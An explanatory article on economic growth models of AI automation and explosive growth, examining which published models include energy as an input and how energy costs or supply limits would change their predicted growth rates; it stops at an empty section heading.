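# How energy is represented in models of AI-driven explosive growth

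## How growth models produce explosive growth, and where energy could enter

Economists and AI researchers use mathematical models to estimate how fast the world economy would grow if machines could do the work people do now. World output, or gross world product, grows by roughly 3% a year. Growth is much faster in many models once AI can replace human labour, and in some the growth rate never stops rising. Most models calculate output from labour, capital (machines, buildings, computers) and ideas. Energy is usually left out, although every machine would need it.

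*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) defines explosive growth as growth of gross world product above 30% a year, about ten times the recent rate. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) keeps the 30% threshold but measures growth against the highest output of any earlier year, so that a rebound from a crash does not count. An economy growing at 30% a year doubles in less than three years, compared with about 23 years at 3%. A tenfold increase in the growth rate has a precedent of sorts, since by Davidson's account growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3% a year and then a few hundred to reach 3%.

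### Inputs and output

A production function is a formula that gives output from the quantities of inputs. In a bakery, for example, 10 ovens and 20 bakers might make 1,000 loaves a day. The bakery's production function gives the daily number of loaves for every combination of ovens and bakers. Growth models use a production function for a whole economy, with capital K and labour L as inputs and Y as output.

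Returns to scale describe how much output rises when all inputs rise in the same proportion. If doubling a bakery's ovens and bakers doubles the number of loaves, returns are constant. The usual reason to expect this is the replication argument, which is that the owner could build an identical bakery next door. The second bakery can use the same recipe without taking it away from the first. If the owner doubles the ovens and bakers and also finds a recipe that doubles what each of them produces, output quadruples, so returns are increasing once ideas count as an input. Returns to scale can be written as an exponent d, where doubling the inputs multiplies output by 2^d. This is 2 when d = 1 and about 1.6 when d = 0.68.

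An input is accumulable if more output leads to more of it. Ovens are accumulable because a bakery can spend its earnings on more of them. The land under the bakery is a fixed factor because investment can't make more of it. Davidson argues that labour was accumulable until about 1880, because extra output fed more people, whose ideas raised output again. Then richer families began to have fewer children, so extra output no longer led to more people, and growth settled at a roughly constant rate. AI that can do a baker's job would make labour accumulable again, since a firm can buy more of it.

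A cost share is the spending on an input divided by the value of output. If the bakery sells $1,000 of bread and pays $700 in wages, labour's cost share is 70%. Energy's cost share is the bakery's spending on fuel and electricity divided by the same $1,000. Trammell and Korinek (2023) explain in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* that competition pushes the price of each input towards the value of the extra output that one more unit of it yields. So if an input has a cost share of 5%, using 1% more of it raises output by about 0.05%. This holds only for small changes.

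### How easily one input replaces another

The elasticity of substitution matters more for large changes. It is the percentage by which firms raise their use of one input, relative to another, when its relative price falls by 1%. Left and right shoes have an elasticity of zero because people buy them in pairs whatever their relative price. Inputs are complements if their elasticity is below one and substitutes if it is above one.

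A CES function (for "constant elasticity of substitution") is a production function that holds this number constant at any chosen value σ:

Y = [a K^ρ + (1 − a) L^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The weight a lies between zero and one, and ρ is negative for complements. At σ = 1 the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas function, Y = K^a L^(1−a), in which each input's cost share equals its exponent regardless of prices or quantities. With a = 0.3, doubling the machines raises output by 23%, and their owners still receive 30% of output.

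The table below works through an economy that starts with one unit of machines, one unit of labour, equal weights and an output of 1.

| Elasticity | Labour used per machine if the relative wage doubles | Wage bill relative to spending on machines | Output if machines rise 100-fold and labour stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | unchanged | doubles | 1 |
| 0.5 | falls 29% | rises 41% | 2 |
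| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | falls 50% | unchanged | 10 |
| 2 | falls 75% | falls 50% | 30 |

With an elasticity of 0.5, output cannot pass 2 even with infinitely many machines, and after the hundredfold increase labour already receives 99% of income. With an elasticity of one or more, output has no ceiling. Trammell and Korinek read the evidence as showing that the elasticity between capital and labour is at or below one today, which is why accumulating machines has not been enough to sustain growth.

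### Automation task by task

One family of models splits production into many tasks and treats them as complements, as in bread-making, where kneading ten times as much dough is worth little if nobody bakes it. Automation moves a task from people to machines.

In the version that Trammell and Korinek set out, people leave the automated tasks once machines are plentiful and crowd into the tasks that remain. Each time the remaining share of tasks halves, every remaining task gets twice as much labour, and output rises as though each worker had become more productive. Automating a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year therefore gives steady exponential growth, rather like that of the past two centuries. Full automation changes the picture, because machines and people then become perfect substitutes:

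Y = A K + B L

Here A is the output that one unit of machinery produces in a year, and some of that output can be more machinery. If the economy saves a fraction s of its output, its annual growth rate tends towards s times A. For example, saving 20% with A = 1.5 would give growth of 30% a year.

Automation might also be incomplete. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate the effect if a fraction f of tasks can't be automated while cheap machine input is abundant in all the others. The economy's ordinary inputs then concentrate on the remaining tasks, and output rises by a factor of f^((1−ρ)/ρ). If a tenth of tasks remain and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5 (ρ = −1), output rises a hundredfold. This gain happens only once, but if it took about 17 years or less, growth would average at least 30% a year over that period. If tasks must be done in nearly fixed proportions, output rises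 only tenfold.

The calculation's weak point is its assumption of unlimited input into the automated tasks. Erdil and Besiroglu themselves estimated that all the computing hardware of 2023 could run at most about 100 million simulated workers. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), accumulating data and capital extends the range of automated tasks, so output can become unbounded in finite time even if capital and labour are complements at any given level of automation.

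### Ideas that get harder to find

The other family puts the engine of growth in research. In a semi-endogenous growth model, research produces ideas, ideas raise the productivity A of everything else, and each idea makes the next one harder to find:

(growth rate of A) ∝ A^(−φ) R^λ

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", and R is the amount of research. The exponent φ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The exponent λ measures how well research scales, and is below one if researchers get in each other's way. Since A^(−φ) shrinks as A rises, productivity can keep growing at a steady rate only if research keeps growing too. Productivity growth then settles at λ/φ times the growth rate of research. If λ/φ is one third, a research workforce that grows by 3% a year yields productivity growth of 1% a year. As long as people do the research, the long-run rate of productivity growth therefore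 depends on population growth.

Trammell and Korinek show that when AI takes over research but production still needs people, growth becomes hyperbolic only if λ/φ exceeds one. In hyperbolic growth, the growth rate keeps rising and modeled output becomes infinite at a finite date. An economy-wide estimate of λ/φ is about one third, well below that threshold. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) finds the same threshold for AI that improves its own efficiency on a constant stock of computing power, where better software acts as a larger research staff. That loop could run with hardly any more chips or electricity than at the start.

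Some fields may meet this condition on their own. Trammell and Korinek infer a ratio of about 5 for semiconductors and more than 1 for software, before counting help from other industries. Progress in one field can also help research in another. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models these links between research sectors, along with the extra research that higher output pays for. In its simulation, automating all software research and 5% of research elsewhere leads to a singularity (the paper's term for growth without bound) within six years.

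### The condition for hyperbolic growth

The central result concerns an economy where machines can do both production and research. Erdil and Besiroglu write output as

Y = A K^β

K now covers everything that investment can add, including AI workers, and β is the returns to scale on all of K. Fixed shares of output go to research and new capital. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(−φ) Y^λ, and the growth rate of K is proportional to Y/K.

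The growth rate of output is the growth rate of A plus β times the growth rate of K. Rearranging the production function gives K = (Y/A)^(1/β), which removes K from the sum:

(growth rate of Y) = c₁ A^(−φ) Y^λ + c₂ A^(1/β) Y^(1−1/β)

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. The first term is the contribution of research and falls as A rises. The second is the contribution of investment and increases with A. So if ideas have run ahead of machines, research slows but new machines pay off handsomely, and if ideas lag behind, research is easy. One term makes up for the other.

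A standard inequality turns this into a guarantee. The sum of two positive terms is never smaller than their weighted geometric mean (the product of the terms, each raised to its weight, with weights that add up to one). Erdil and Besiroglu choose the weight 1/(1 + βφ) for the first term, because A then cancels out:

(growth rate of Y) ≥ c Y^ε, with ε = (λ/φ + β − 1) / (1/φ + β)

The denominator is always positive, so the sign of ε depends on the numerator. If λ/φ + β is greater than 1, ε is positive, so a bigger economy grows faster and growth is hyperbolic. If the sum is exactly 1, steady exponential growth is possible. If it is below 1, growth fades unless something outside the loop, such as population growth, sustains it.

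*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020) estimates λ/φ at about 0.32 for the US economy, so growth explodes only if β exceeds 1 − 0.32 = 0.68. With human labour in fixed supply, β is closer to capital's present cost share of about 0.3. The sum of β and λ/φ is then about 0.62, and growth does not explode. If AI allows investment to increase the supply of labour, β is 1 by the replication argument and the sum is 1.32. That leaves a fair margin, because doubling every machine and AI worker would need to raise output by only a little more than 60% for growth to explode. An essential input that investment cannot increase would reduce that margin.

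Trammell and Korinek cite a newer estimate of λ/φ, about 0.6, which corrects for the declining average ability of researchers as the profession grows. It would lower the threshold from 0.68 to 0.4. A different theory of research would be a bigger problem for the threshold. If experiments must be run in sequence and extra researchers soon add nothing, productivity growth has a maximum speed, and the feedback from ideas no longer works as the derivation requires.

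The condition also does not determine how soon growth reaches 30%, which depends on the constants. With illustrative values of 10% initial annual growth and ε = 0.25, growth passes 30% after about 27 years, when output has multiplied 81-fold, and output becomes infinite after 40 years. Nobody takes infinite output literally. Davidson answers the objection by saying that models hold only within limits and can still be informative before they reach them. That is reasonable, but it means we need to find out where the limits are, and an economy 81 times its original size needs a lot of energy unless it uses energy very differently.

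### Digital workers without new ideas

Hyperbolic growth is not the only way to reach 30%. Erdil and Besiroglu also consider an economy in which technology stands still and only the number of workers changes:

Y = A L^0.7 K^0.3

L counts people and AI systems alike, and an AI system that does one person's work costs c dollars in computing and electricity. The economy saves a fraction s of its output and splits the savings between AI workers and other capital. Growth is fastest when 70% goes to AI workers, matching labour's exponent. Both stocks then expand in step, returns are constant, and output grows exponentially at a rate that depends on s and c. Using US figures for output, capital and employment to pin down A, and ignoring depreciation, they get

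(growth rate of Y) ≈ 1,262 × s / c^0.7

Multiplying rough estimates of the human brain's computing speed (perhaps 10^15 operations a second) and the price of that speed in 2023 hardware gives a c of about $15,000 per worker. A saving rate of 20%, which is ordinary for rich countries, then gives growth of 30% a year.

It only just does so. If the brain performs 10^16 operations a second, which is also within the range of estimates, c rises to $150,000 and growth drops to about 6%. If machines wear out at 30% a year, the saving rate has to double. A lag of a little over three years between saving and working equipment cuts growth from 30% to about 19%. Erdil and Besiroglu consider the lag small next to the uncertainty about costs, and they expect c to fall as hardware gets cheaper, with the price of computing halving roughly every two and a half years. But they leave out robots, which would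 raise c, since an industrial robot can cost around $100,000.

Another worry is that a larger population ordinarily buys more of the same goods, whereas growth from AI workers would require a fixed number of people to multiply their consumption. Erdil and Besiroglu give this objection some weight but reply that average households could consume as much as rich ones do now without any new technology. The saving rate is also uncertain. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) centres its analysis on that rate, arguing that automation can sustain itself once the income from machines and artificial labour generates enough saving to pay for the next round of automation.

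### Where energy could enter

The most direct way to add energy is as an input to the whole economy, next to capital and labour, so that Y = F(K, L, E). Steel, transport, heating and computing all use E. The effect on growth then depends on two of the properties defined above, whether investment can increase E and how easily other inputs can replace it. We can't infer either property from a small energy cost share today, since the table shows how quickly a scarce complement can come to receive nearly all income.

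Energy can also enter as an input to running AI. The cost of a digital worker, c, already includes energy, but the model holds c constant. Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge that their calculation ignores the effect of rising demand on the price of computing. If rapid growth in the number of AI workers raised electricity and chip prices until c doubled, growth in their formula would fall from 30% to about 18%. When energy enters a model this way, it limits the number of AI workers directly and the rest of the economy only through them.

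The last place energy could enter is its own production. Solar panels, reactors and power lines take capital, labour and energy to build. In a model that includes this, energy supply is endogenous, meaning that the model determines it from how much the economy invests in it, and energy can be accumulated like ovens or AI workers. How fast energy supply can grow then depends on construction times and on the energy return on investment (EROI), the energy an installation delivers divided by the energy used to build and run it. An installation with an EROI of 10 returns ten units of energy for every unit put in, but it may take decades to do so, and an economy growing at 30% a year needs energy to build the next installations long before then.

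## Which published models contain energy

Few of the best-known models include energy in any of these ways. Energy is part of a model's equations only if one of the symbols stands for it and output depends on that symbol. Many papers mention electricity or natural resources only in the surrounding text, which doesn't affect their models' growth rates. A few models have an unspecified scarce input, which a reader could take to mean energy.

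By this test, none of twelve works that come up most in the debate has energy as an input of its own.

### Models of the whole economy

The oldest of the twelve is by Hanson (2001), in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*. Its production function, with Hanson's numbers filled in, is

Y = A L^0.25 K^0.5 M^0.02

Here A is the general level of technology, and L is labour by people and by machines intelligent enough to replace them. M is ordinary computers, and K is all other capital, including education and improvements to land. A power station would count as K, but the equation doesn't make computers depend on power stations, so a computer without electricity would add as much to output as one with it.

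Hanson assumes that computer prices halve every two years, general technology improves by 1% a year and the human population grows by 1.5% a year. The economy grows by 4.3% a year while intelligent machines are too expensive to build, and by 45% a year once firms start building them. The exponents on the inputs add up to 0.77, so doubling every input raises output by about 70%. A fixed input with an exponent of 0.23 would have the same effect, but Hanson chose diminishing returns to keep growth from accelerating forever, not to represent a scarcity of land or energy.

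*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) uses a task-based model that leaves out energy. Its tasks need only people or machines. The paper mentions electricity as one of the technologies that helped to automate work in the last century. It also draws on the economist William Baumol's observation that work whose productivity rises slowly takes up a growing share of spending. Growth may therefore depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve", a description that could fit energy.

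In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2021) also uses capital and labour, and asks whether machines are becoming close enough substitutes for workers to speed up growth. Davidson lists the typical inputs of growth models as capital, labour, human capital (such as skills and experience) and technology.

Trammell and Korinek come closer to putting natural resources into the equations. One section of their survey adds a fixed factor, which they call land, to capital and labour. With steady technological progress, full automation then leads to exponential growth rather than an ever-rising growth rate. They mention energy only when discussing whether the constraint matters. They point out that natural resources receive less than 5% of income, and that the world uses energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight reaches the Earth's surface. They conclude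 that a hard limit on resources is unlikely to constrain growth in the foreseeable future.

They also expect no lasting shortage of the rare-earth metals in electronics, because these are widespread in low concentrations and we can mine and refine them as long as we have the energy. Much of their argument about resources therefore depends on energy. The comparison with sunlight shows how much energy there is, but growth depends on how fast and at what cost people can collect it.

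*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models machines taking over tasks in order of complexity. It also considers an input in fixed supply, which holds back growth and can worsen a fall in wages. This input could represent energy if suitable sites for producing it were limited, but it could equally represent land or minerals.

### Jones and Tonetti's weak links

Bottlenecks are the main subject of Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* Their "weak links" are tasks that limit total output however well the economy performs all the others. Each task needs either capital or labour, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is σ = 0.3. At such a low elasticity, even perfect automation of some tasks achieves little. If s is the share of GDP that a group of tasks accounts for, performing them with infinite productivity multiplies output by

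(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Jones and Tonetti apply this to cognitive work, which they put at a third of GDP. Output would rise by less than a fifth.

In the first half of the paper, Jones and Tonetti measure past automation. They had ChatGPT's Deep Research, an AI research tool, list the essential tasks in several American industries and estimate when machines took them over. They combined the answers with official data on output, capital and labour. They find that the productivity of machines at a given task has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than that of people. They also calculate that if automation had stopped in 1950 while the existing machines kept improving, US private business would have lost at least 87% of its growth in total factor productivity (output growth that extra capital and labour don't explain).

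These numbers depend heavily on the AI tool's estimates. If automation was only half as fast as estimated, the lower bound on the gap between machines and people in private business falls from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1.

In the second half, Jones and Tonetti run the model into the future. Research uses the same output as everything else, so automating production also speeds up research, and new ideas make machines better at more tasks. In one version, machines improve at the pace of US private business as a whole. In the other, the entire economy behaves like the computer industry, where the gap between machines and people is 9.5 percentage points a year. Each version has three variants, in which machines eventually take over every task, people keep 3% of tasks forever, or the human share shrinks towards zero without reaching it.

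At the pace of private business, growth in income per person rises from 2% a year to 2.5% by 2075. Income in 2060 is only 13% higher than under constant growth, and the three variants are indistinguishable for 75 years. At the pace of the computer industry, growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always require people.

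The difference comes from the strength of the feedback between ideas, automation and investment, which Jones and Tonetti summarise in a number Φ. Growth explodes if Φ is above one. In the variant where the human share shrinks towards zero, Φ is about 2 for the computer industry and 0.95 for private business. When Φ is below one, the growth rate of income per person tends towards

Φ / (1 − Φ) × population growth

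With population growth of 1%, a Φ of 0.95 gives economic growth of 19% a year in the very long run. A Φ of 0.97 would give 32%, so we can't really tell from the model whether growth would end up above or below 30%. The more robust result is that the economy takes a long time to reach its long-run growth rate.

Jones and Tonetti's model leaves out energy, land and materials, so none of its bottlenecks is a physical resource. Their examples of work that may stay with people for decades are comforting a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten classroom. Capital grows as the economy invests 20% of its output and shrinks as 5% of the capital wears out each year. The list of tasks also excludes energy, land and materials, because Jones and Tonetti told the AI tool to include only tasks that people could in principle do themselves.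 That rule would allow operating a steel furnace but not supplying its heat.

*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026) also describes weak links as tasks that people still have to do. For example, computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. If energy were also a weak link, it would remain one after every human task was automated. The variants with full automation have no weak links left, so their growth explodes.

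### Models of computing power and AI research

In some newer models, computing power is the input that matters most. Davidson's later model, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says about Takeoff Speeds* (2023), combines labour and capital with computing power and the software that runs on it. *We Won't Be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) considers an economy in which computing power can do all economically valuable work. Output eventually becomes a weighted sum of computing power and labour, and grows because computing power grows. Chips run on electricity, but neither model includes electricity as a separate quantity.

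Other models focus on AI research. The model of linked research sectors by Davidson and colleagues has no energy input. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) examines how much better AI speeds up the development of the next generation. In its model, human researchers, AI systems and the computing power they both use produce better algorithms, and AI capabilities depend on algorithms, data and computing power for training.

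Cunningham and colleagues examine what it would take for AI progress to keep accelerating without any growth in hardware or human staff. They find that each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of AI performance, would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. They roughly estimate that the increase for recent models is 9%. Because the calculation holds hardware constant, a shortage of electricity for new chips can't affect it.

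In the larger model, economic output pays for more computing power, and 1% more output is assumed to lead to 1% more new computing power. The paper mentions electricity only in the discussion, as one of several things that may constrain the growth of computing. In an electricity shortage, 1% more output would yield less than 1% more working chips, which would weaken every feedback loop that runs through hardware.

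*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, by Toby Ord, doesn't model economic output. In its basic equation, how fast AI improves depends only on how capable AI already is. Ord adds a ceiling by subtracting a term that is negligible at first but eventually cancels all progress. Limited physical resources are one possible reason for such a ceiling, since our solar system has only one star.

Ord also stresses the generation time, the time it takes to go around the feedback loop once. Capability can't become infinite at a finite date unless the generation time shrinks towards zero. His examples of slow loops involve chip-making equipment and the training of new models, but the same limit would apply to a loop that required a new power station each time.

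Two models outside the twelve go further. GATE, which the research group Epoch AI released in 2025, has both a fixed factor and a ceiling on computing power. In the economist Derek Lemoine's model, the economy builds its own energy supply. Lemoine says that the literature on robots generally ignores energy, and the table, which also includes Erdil and Besiroglu's model of digital workers, supports this.

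| Model | Inputs | Place of energy | Treatment of supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson | Labour, computers, other capital | None | Not modelled |
| Aghion, Jones and Jones | Capital and labour across tasks, ideas | Electricity as an example of past automation | Not modelled |
| Nordhaus | Capital, labour | None | Not modelled |
| Davidson (2021) | Capital, labour, human capital, technology | None among the typical inputs | Not modelled |
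| Davidson (2023) | Capital, labour, computing power, software | Implicit in computing power | Not modelled |
| Trammell and Korinek | Capital, labour, technology, and land in one version | Discussion only, though land could stand for it | Land is fixed |
| Korinek and Suh | Capital and labour across tasks, and a scarce factor in one version | The scarce factor could stand for it | Scarce factor is fixed |
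| Restrepo | Computing power, labour | Implicit in computing power | Not modelled |
| Jones and Tonetti | Capital and labour across tasks, ideas | None | Not modelled |
| Davidson and colleagues | Research in linked sectors, funding from output | None | Not modelled |
| *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* | AI capability | Discussion of resource limits | A ceiling on capability could reflect it |
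| Cunningham and colleagues | Researchers, AI, computing power, data | Discussion of limits on computing | Not modelled |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Human and AI workers, other capital, technology | Inside the cost of an AI worker | Unlimited at a constant price |
| GATE | Labour, capital, computing power, a fixed factor | Implicit in the fixed factor and a ceiling on computing | Fixed |
| Lemoine | Energy among the inputs | In the equations | The economy builds it |

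### Energy inside other quantities

A model without an energy input still contains assumptions about energy, usually within another parameter that the modeller holds constant or changes at a steady rate.

In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, that number is the $15,000 cost of a digital worker. Without new technology, every AI worker needs as much electricity as the first. The H100, a leading AI chip of 2023, draws about 700 watts and performs roughly 10^15 operations a second, which is their central estimate for the human brain. A billion such workers would use 700 gigawatts, around a fifth of the world's average electricity generation. If the number of workers grew 30% a year, it would reach five billion in just over six years, and they would need about as much electricity as the world generates now. The model allows this growth because it holds the cost of a worker constant.

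Higher electricity prices alone might not slow growth much. If electricity makes up a tenth of the cost of a digital worker, even a tenfold rise in its price wouldn't quite double that cost, and growth would stay above 18%. But if the extra electricity weren't available at any price, the number of digital workers would stop growing.

Hanson's model makes the stronger assumption that machines have no running costs, only a purchase price that halves every two years. After 20 years, a machine that used to cost $1,000 costs about $1. If it still used $50 worth of electricity a year, electricity would be nearly its entire cost, and further falls in the purchase price would barely reduce the total.

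We can put this into Hanson's growth formula. Once machines can replace workers, the exponents of labour and computers together make 0.27, and growth is

(1% + 0.27 × annual fall in the cost of machines) / 0.23

Halving every two years is a continuous fall of about 35% a year, which gives growth of 45%. With no fall, the formula gives 1% / 0.23, or about 4.3%, which is the economy's growth rate before the intelligent machines arrived. More efficient chips could prevent the slowdown, but only if the electricity bill for each machine also kept halving every two years.

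### The case for leaving energy out

When a reader asked whether AI could separate economic growth from energy use, Davidson replied that he hadn't looked into it in depth, but that explosive growth would probably bring large increases in both energy use and energy efficiency. More energy might come from a massive expansion of solar power in deserts. Efficiency might improve because AI workers could provide services with less energy than people, technology would advance quickly, and people would buy new products that need very little energy, such as virtual realities. All of this is possible, but he didn't say whether supply and efficiency together would grow fast enough to sustain explosive growth.

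Economists also have more general reasons to leave energy out, one of which is its small share of costs. The formula for weak links partly supports this reason. If energy has a cost share of 5% and an elasticity of 0.3, making it free and unlimited would raise output by only about 2%. But an input's share can also be small because the input is plentiful. Jones and Tonetti report that computers' share of income in US private business fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even though computing power grew enormously. They see this fall as consistent with computers being an input that others can't easily replace. By the same reasoning, energy's share would rise if energy became scarce.

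Another reason is that GDP counts value added, which is a firm's sales minus what it buys from other firms. A bakery that sells $1,000 of bread and spends $250 on flour and $50 on electricity contributes $700 to GDP. The $50 counts towards the value added of the power company and its suppliers, who pay it to workers and to the owners of power stations and gas fields. A production function for GDP therefore already covers the capital and labour that produce energy. Adding the bakery's electricity to GDP as well would count it twice.

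Jones and Tonetti follow this convention. Their main source for individual industries is a KLEMS (capital, labour, energy, materials and services) account, but they use value added, so the shares of capital and labour add up to one. This choice doesn't seem to matter much for historical estimates, since Young (2025) included purchases from other firms and found the same puzzling decline in the measured productivity of capital as they did.

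Using value added only determines how to count the electricity. To estimate how much bread the bakery could make without that electricity, we need to know whether the economy can produce more energy when it needs to.

This leads to the best argument for leaving energy out, which is that people make energy with capital and labour. Take a fully automated economy with Y = A K, and suppose that every $100 of machines needs $10 of power stations. Only 100 of every 110 dollars of capital is then in machines, so

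Y = A K / 1.1

where K includes the power stations. With A = 1.5 and a saving rate of 20%, growth is about 27% a year instead of 30%. Energy is just another kind of capital here, and a modeller could leave it out and use a slightly lower A.

This works only if the $10 stays at $10. Suppose instead that the economy uses the best sites first, so that energy gets more expensive as supply grows. We can write the capital needed to supply an amount of energy E as

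(capital in energy supply) ∝ E^(1+η)

where η measures how quickly costs rise. Each doubling of supply then multiplies the capital needed per unit of energy by 2^η. If machines always need the same amount of energy, power stations eventually absorb nearly all capital, and the number of working machines grows only in proportion to K^(1/(1+η)).

Hyperbolic growth requires λ/φ + β to exceed one, where β is the returns to scale, here equal to the exponent 1/(1+η). The table's values are based on the estimate of 0.32 for λ/φ and on the assumption that new ideas raise output without raising energy use.

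| Rise in capital per unit of energy with each doubling of supply | β | λ/φ + β | Long-run growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.32 | Hyperbolic |
| 20% | 0.79 | 1.11 | Hyperbolic |
| 39% | 0.68 | 1.00 | Borderline |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 | Fades |
| Supply cannot grow | 0 | 0.32 | Fades |

Hyperbolic growth can continue despite a moderate rise in the cost of energy if ideas keep improving. An economy without new ideas can't sustain steady 30% growth under the same rise, because any β below one slows growth as capital accumulates. The condition for hyperbolic growth also becomes stricter if better machines need more energy.

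Energy might also get cheaper as supply expands, as solar panels have done, and models without energy would then underestimate growth. Leaving energy out is harmless if its cost stays roughly constant and investment can provide everything that energy supply needs. But money can't always buy permission to build, for example. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that local opposition stopped at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and power stations and transmission lines need permission too.

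## Energy as an input with a constant share of costs

The mildest way to put energy into a growth model is to make it one more input of a Cobb-Douglas function. In an economy where machines can do all the work, output is then

Y = A K^(1−μ) E^μ

Here K covers everything that investment can increase, including AI workers, and E is energy. As in any Cobb-Douglas function, energy's share of costs equals its exponent, μ, however scarce energy gets. With μ = 0.05, halving the energy supply lowers output by only 3.4%.

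Without energy (μ = 0), output is Y = A K and can grow at the same rate forever. Coefficient Giving's *catchup growth technical note* says this holds provided no fixed factor becomes a binding constraint, and lists energy, land and materials among the factors that could become one.

### The fixed factor in GATE

*GATE* (Epoch AI, 2025) has an input of this kind, though it isn't labeled as energy. The model has three linked parts. In the first, spending on chips, chip research and better algorithms determines the economy's effective computing power. The second turns computing power into automation. Larger training runs let AI do a larger share of tasks, starting from 10%, and the computing power available for running AI determines how many digital workers do them. The third calculates output. A planner with perfect foresight divides this output between consumption and various investments,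 including more chips and research, to make people as well off as possible over time.

The output equation is

Y = A T^(1−α−μ) K^α F^μ

T combines the work of people and digital workers across complementary tasks. K is narrower than before because it excludes computing hardware, and its exponent α is 0.35 by default. F is a factor in fixed supply, such as land or natural resources, and can represent energy if we assume that energy supply can't grow. A is constant, so AI speeds up growth only by adding workers.

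μ is zero by default, which removes F from the equation, though users can raise μ to 0.3. The model's best-known results therefore leave scarce resources out of the output equation. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that with default settings growth can exceed 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks, and passes 30% a year when AI can do between 50% and 70% of them. They call the model's prediction of 23% growth in 2027 extremely unlikely. To slow the model down, they made investors uncertain about how far automation would go, weakened the incentive to do research and stopped workers from changing jobs. None of these changes involves F. Growth still reached 12% when AI could do 40% of tasks, and became explosive at around full automation. Epoch AI also warns users that the model's numbers are much less reliable than its qualitative behaviour.

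A positive μ would lower the exponent on T from 0.65 to 0.65 − μ, since α doesn't change, so extra digital workers would add less to output. We calculate from the equation that ten times as much work from people and AI, with the same capital, multiplies output by 4.5 when μ is zero, by 3.5 when it is 0.1 and by 2.2 when it is 0.3.

The feedback from research also weakens, but it starts out very strong. With GATE's default values, 1% more research spending eventually makes hardware about 1.8% better and software about 0.4% better. If AI can do every task and the economy raises all its investments by 1%, T eventually rises by about 3.3%, because there are more chips, better chips and better algorithms, while K rises by 1%. Output rises by 2.5% if μ is zero and by 1.5% if μ is 0.3. Growth accelerates whenever 1% more investment raises output by more than 1%, so even the largest μ that GATE permits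 would not prevent acceleration, although the model's extra costs for rapid expansion would slow it. The fixed factor makes growth fade only once chips and algorithms reach the limits that GATE sets for them, because 1% more investment then adds only 1 − μ percent to output.

F also represents an energy shortage rather oddly, because it makes the whole economy less productive without reducing the number of digital workers. That number depends on computing power, which GATE caps separately. In a review of the model that Epoch AI published, the economist Ben Golub questions the idea of accumulating digital workers. In Golub's view, the economy accumulates algorithms, software and specialised machines, and people switch the workers on and off as needed. A data centre without electricity still counts as accumulated capital, but nobody can switch on its workers.

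### Growth with steady technical progress

GATE holds general technology constant. If technology improves at a steady rate instead, a Cobb-Douglas energy input leads to a simple formula for long-run growth. Let g_A be the growth rate of A and g_E that of energy supply. From the production function at the start of this section, output grows at

g_Y = g_A + (1 − μ) g_K + μ g_E

In the long run, capital and output grow at the same rate g. If capital grew faster than output, each machine would produce less and less, leaving less to invest per machine, and capital growth would slow until the two rates matched. Setting both rates equal to g gives

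g = g_A + (1 − μ) g + μ g_E

μ g = g_A + μ g_E

g = g_A/μ + g_E

With technical progress of 1% a year, energy growth of 3% and μ = 0.05, the economy grows by 23% a year. With μ = 0.10 it grows by 13%.

Technical progress of 1% can produce so much growth because its effect compounds through investment in machines. A 1% improvement in technology raises output by 1%, and in the long run the stock of machines rises by 1% as well. With μ = 0.05, those machines add another 0.95% to output, which pays for more machines, and so on. The series 1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + … adds up to 20, which is 1/μ. The sum is much smaller in today's economy because machines can't replace people. If the exponents are 0.3 for capital, 0.65 for labour and 0.05 for energy, it is only 1.4. With a population growing by 1% a year and the same progress and energy growth as before, that economy grows by about 2.6% a year. Automation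 would therefore raise growth from 2.6% to 23% even if technical progress and energy supply grew no faster.

The result depends on the kind of technical progress. If energy becomes 1% more productive each year and nothing else improves, A rises by only μ times 1%, and long-run growth is 1% + 3% = 4%. Growth of 23% requires progress that also makes machines and AI workers more productive.

The next table compares values of μ. Its last column describes a harsher case, in which technology does not improve, energy supply is fixed and growth starts at 30% a year.

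| Energy exponent μ | Long-run growth with 1% progress and 3% more energy a year | Growth after output has risen 100-fold, with no progress and no extra energy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 53% | 27% |
| 0.05 | 23% | 24% |
| 0.10 | 13% | 18% |
| 0.30 | 6% | 4% |

In the harsher case, growth eventually falls to zero, but this takes a very long time if μ is small. For a given saving rate, the growth rate of capital is proportional to output per machine, which falls as K^(−μ). The stock of machines therefore has to increase about a thousandfold for growth to halve if μ is 0.10, and about a millionfold if μ is 0.05.

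Growth would also take a long time to approach the long-run rates in the middle column. With μ = 0.05, an economy that starts out growing at 30% a year would still be growing at more than 28% when its output had risen a hundredfold. One that starts at 10% would need almost two centuries to reach 20%. The formula g_A/μ + g_E is therefore a poor forecast for the first few decades. Growth in that period depends mainly on how much the economy saves and how much output each new machine yields, and a Cobb-Douglas energy input with a small exponent barely changes either.

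### When progress comes from research

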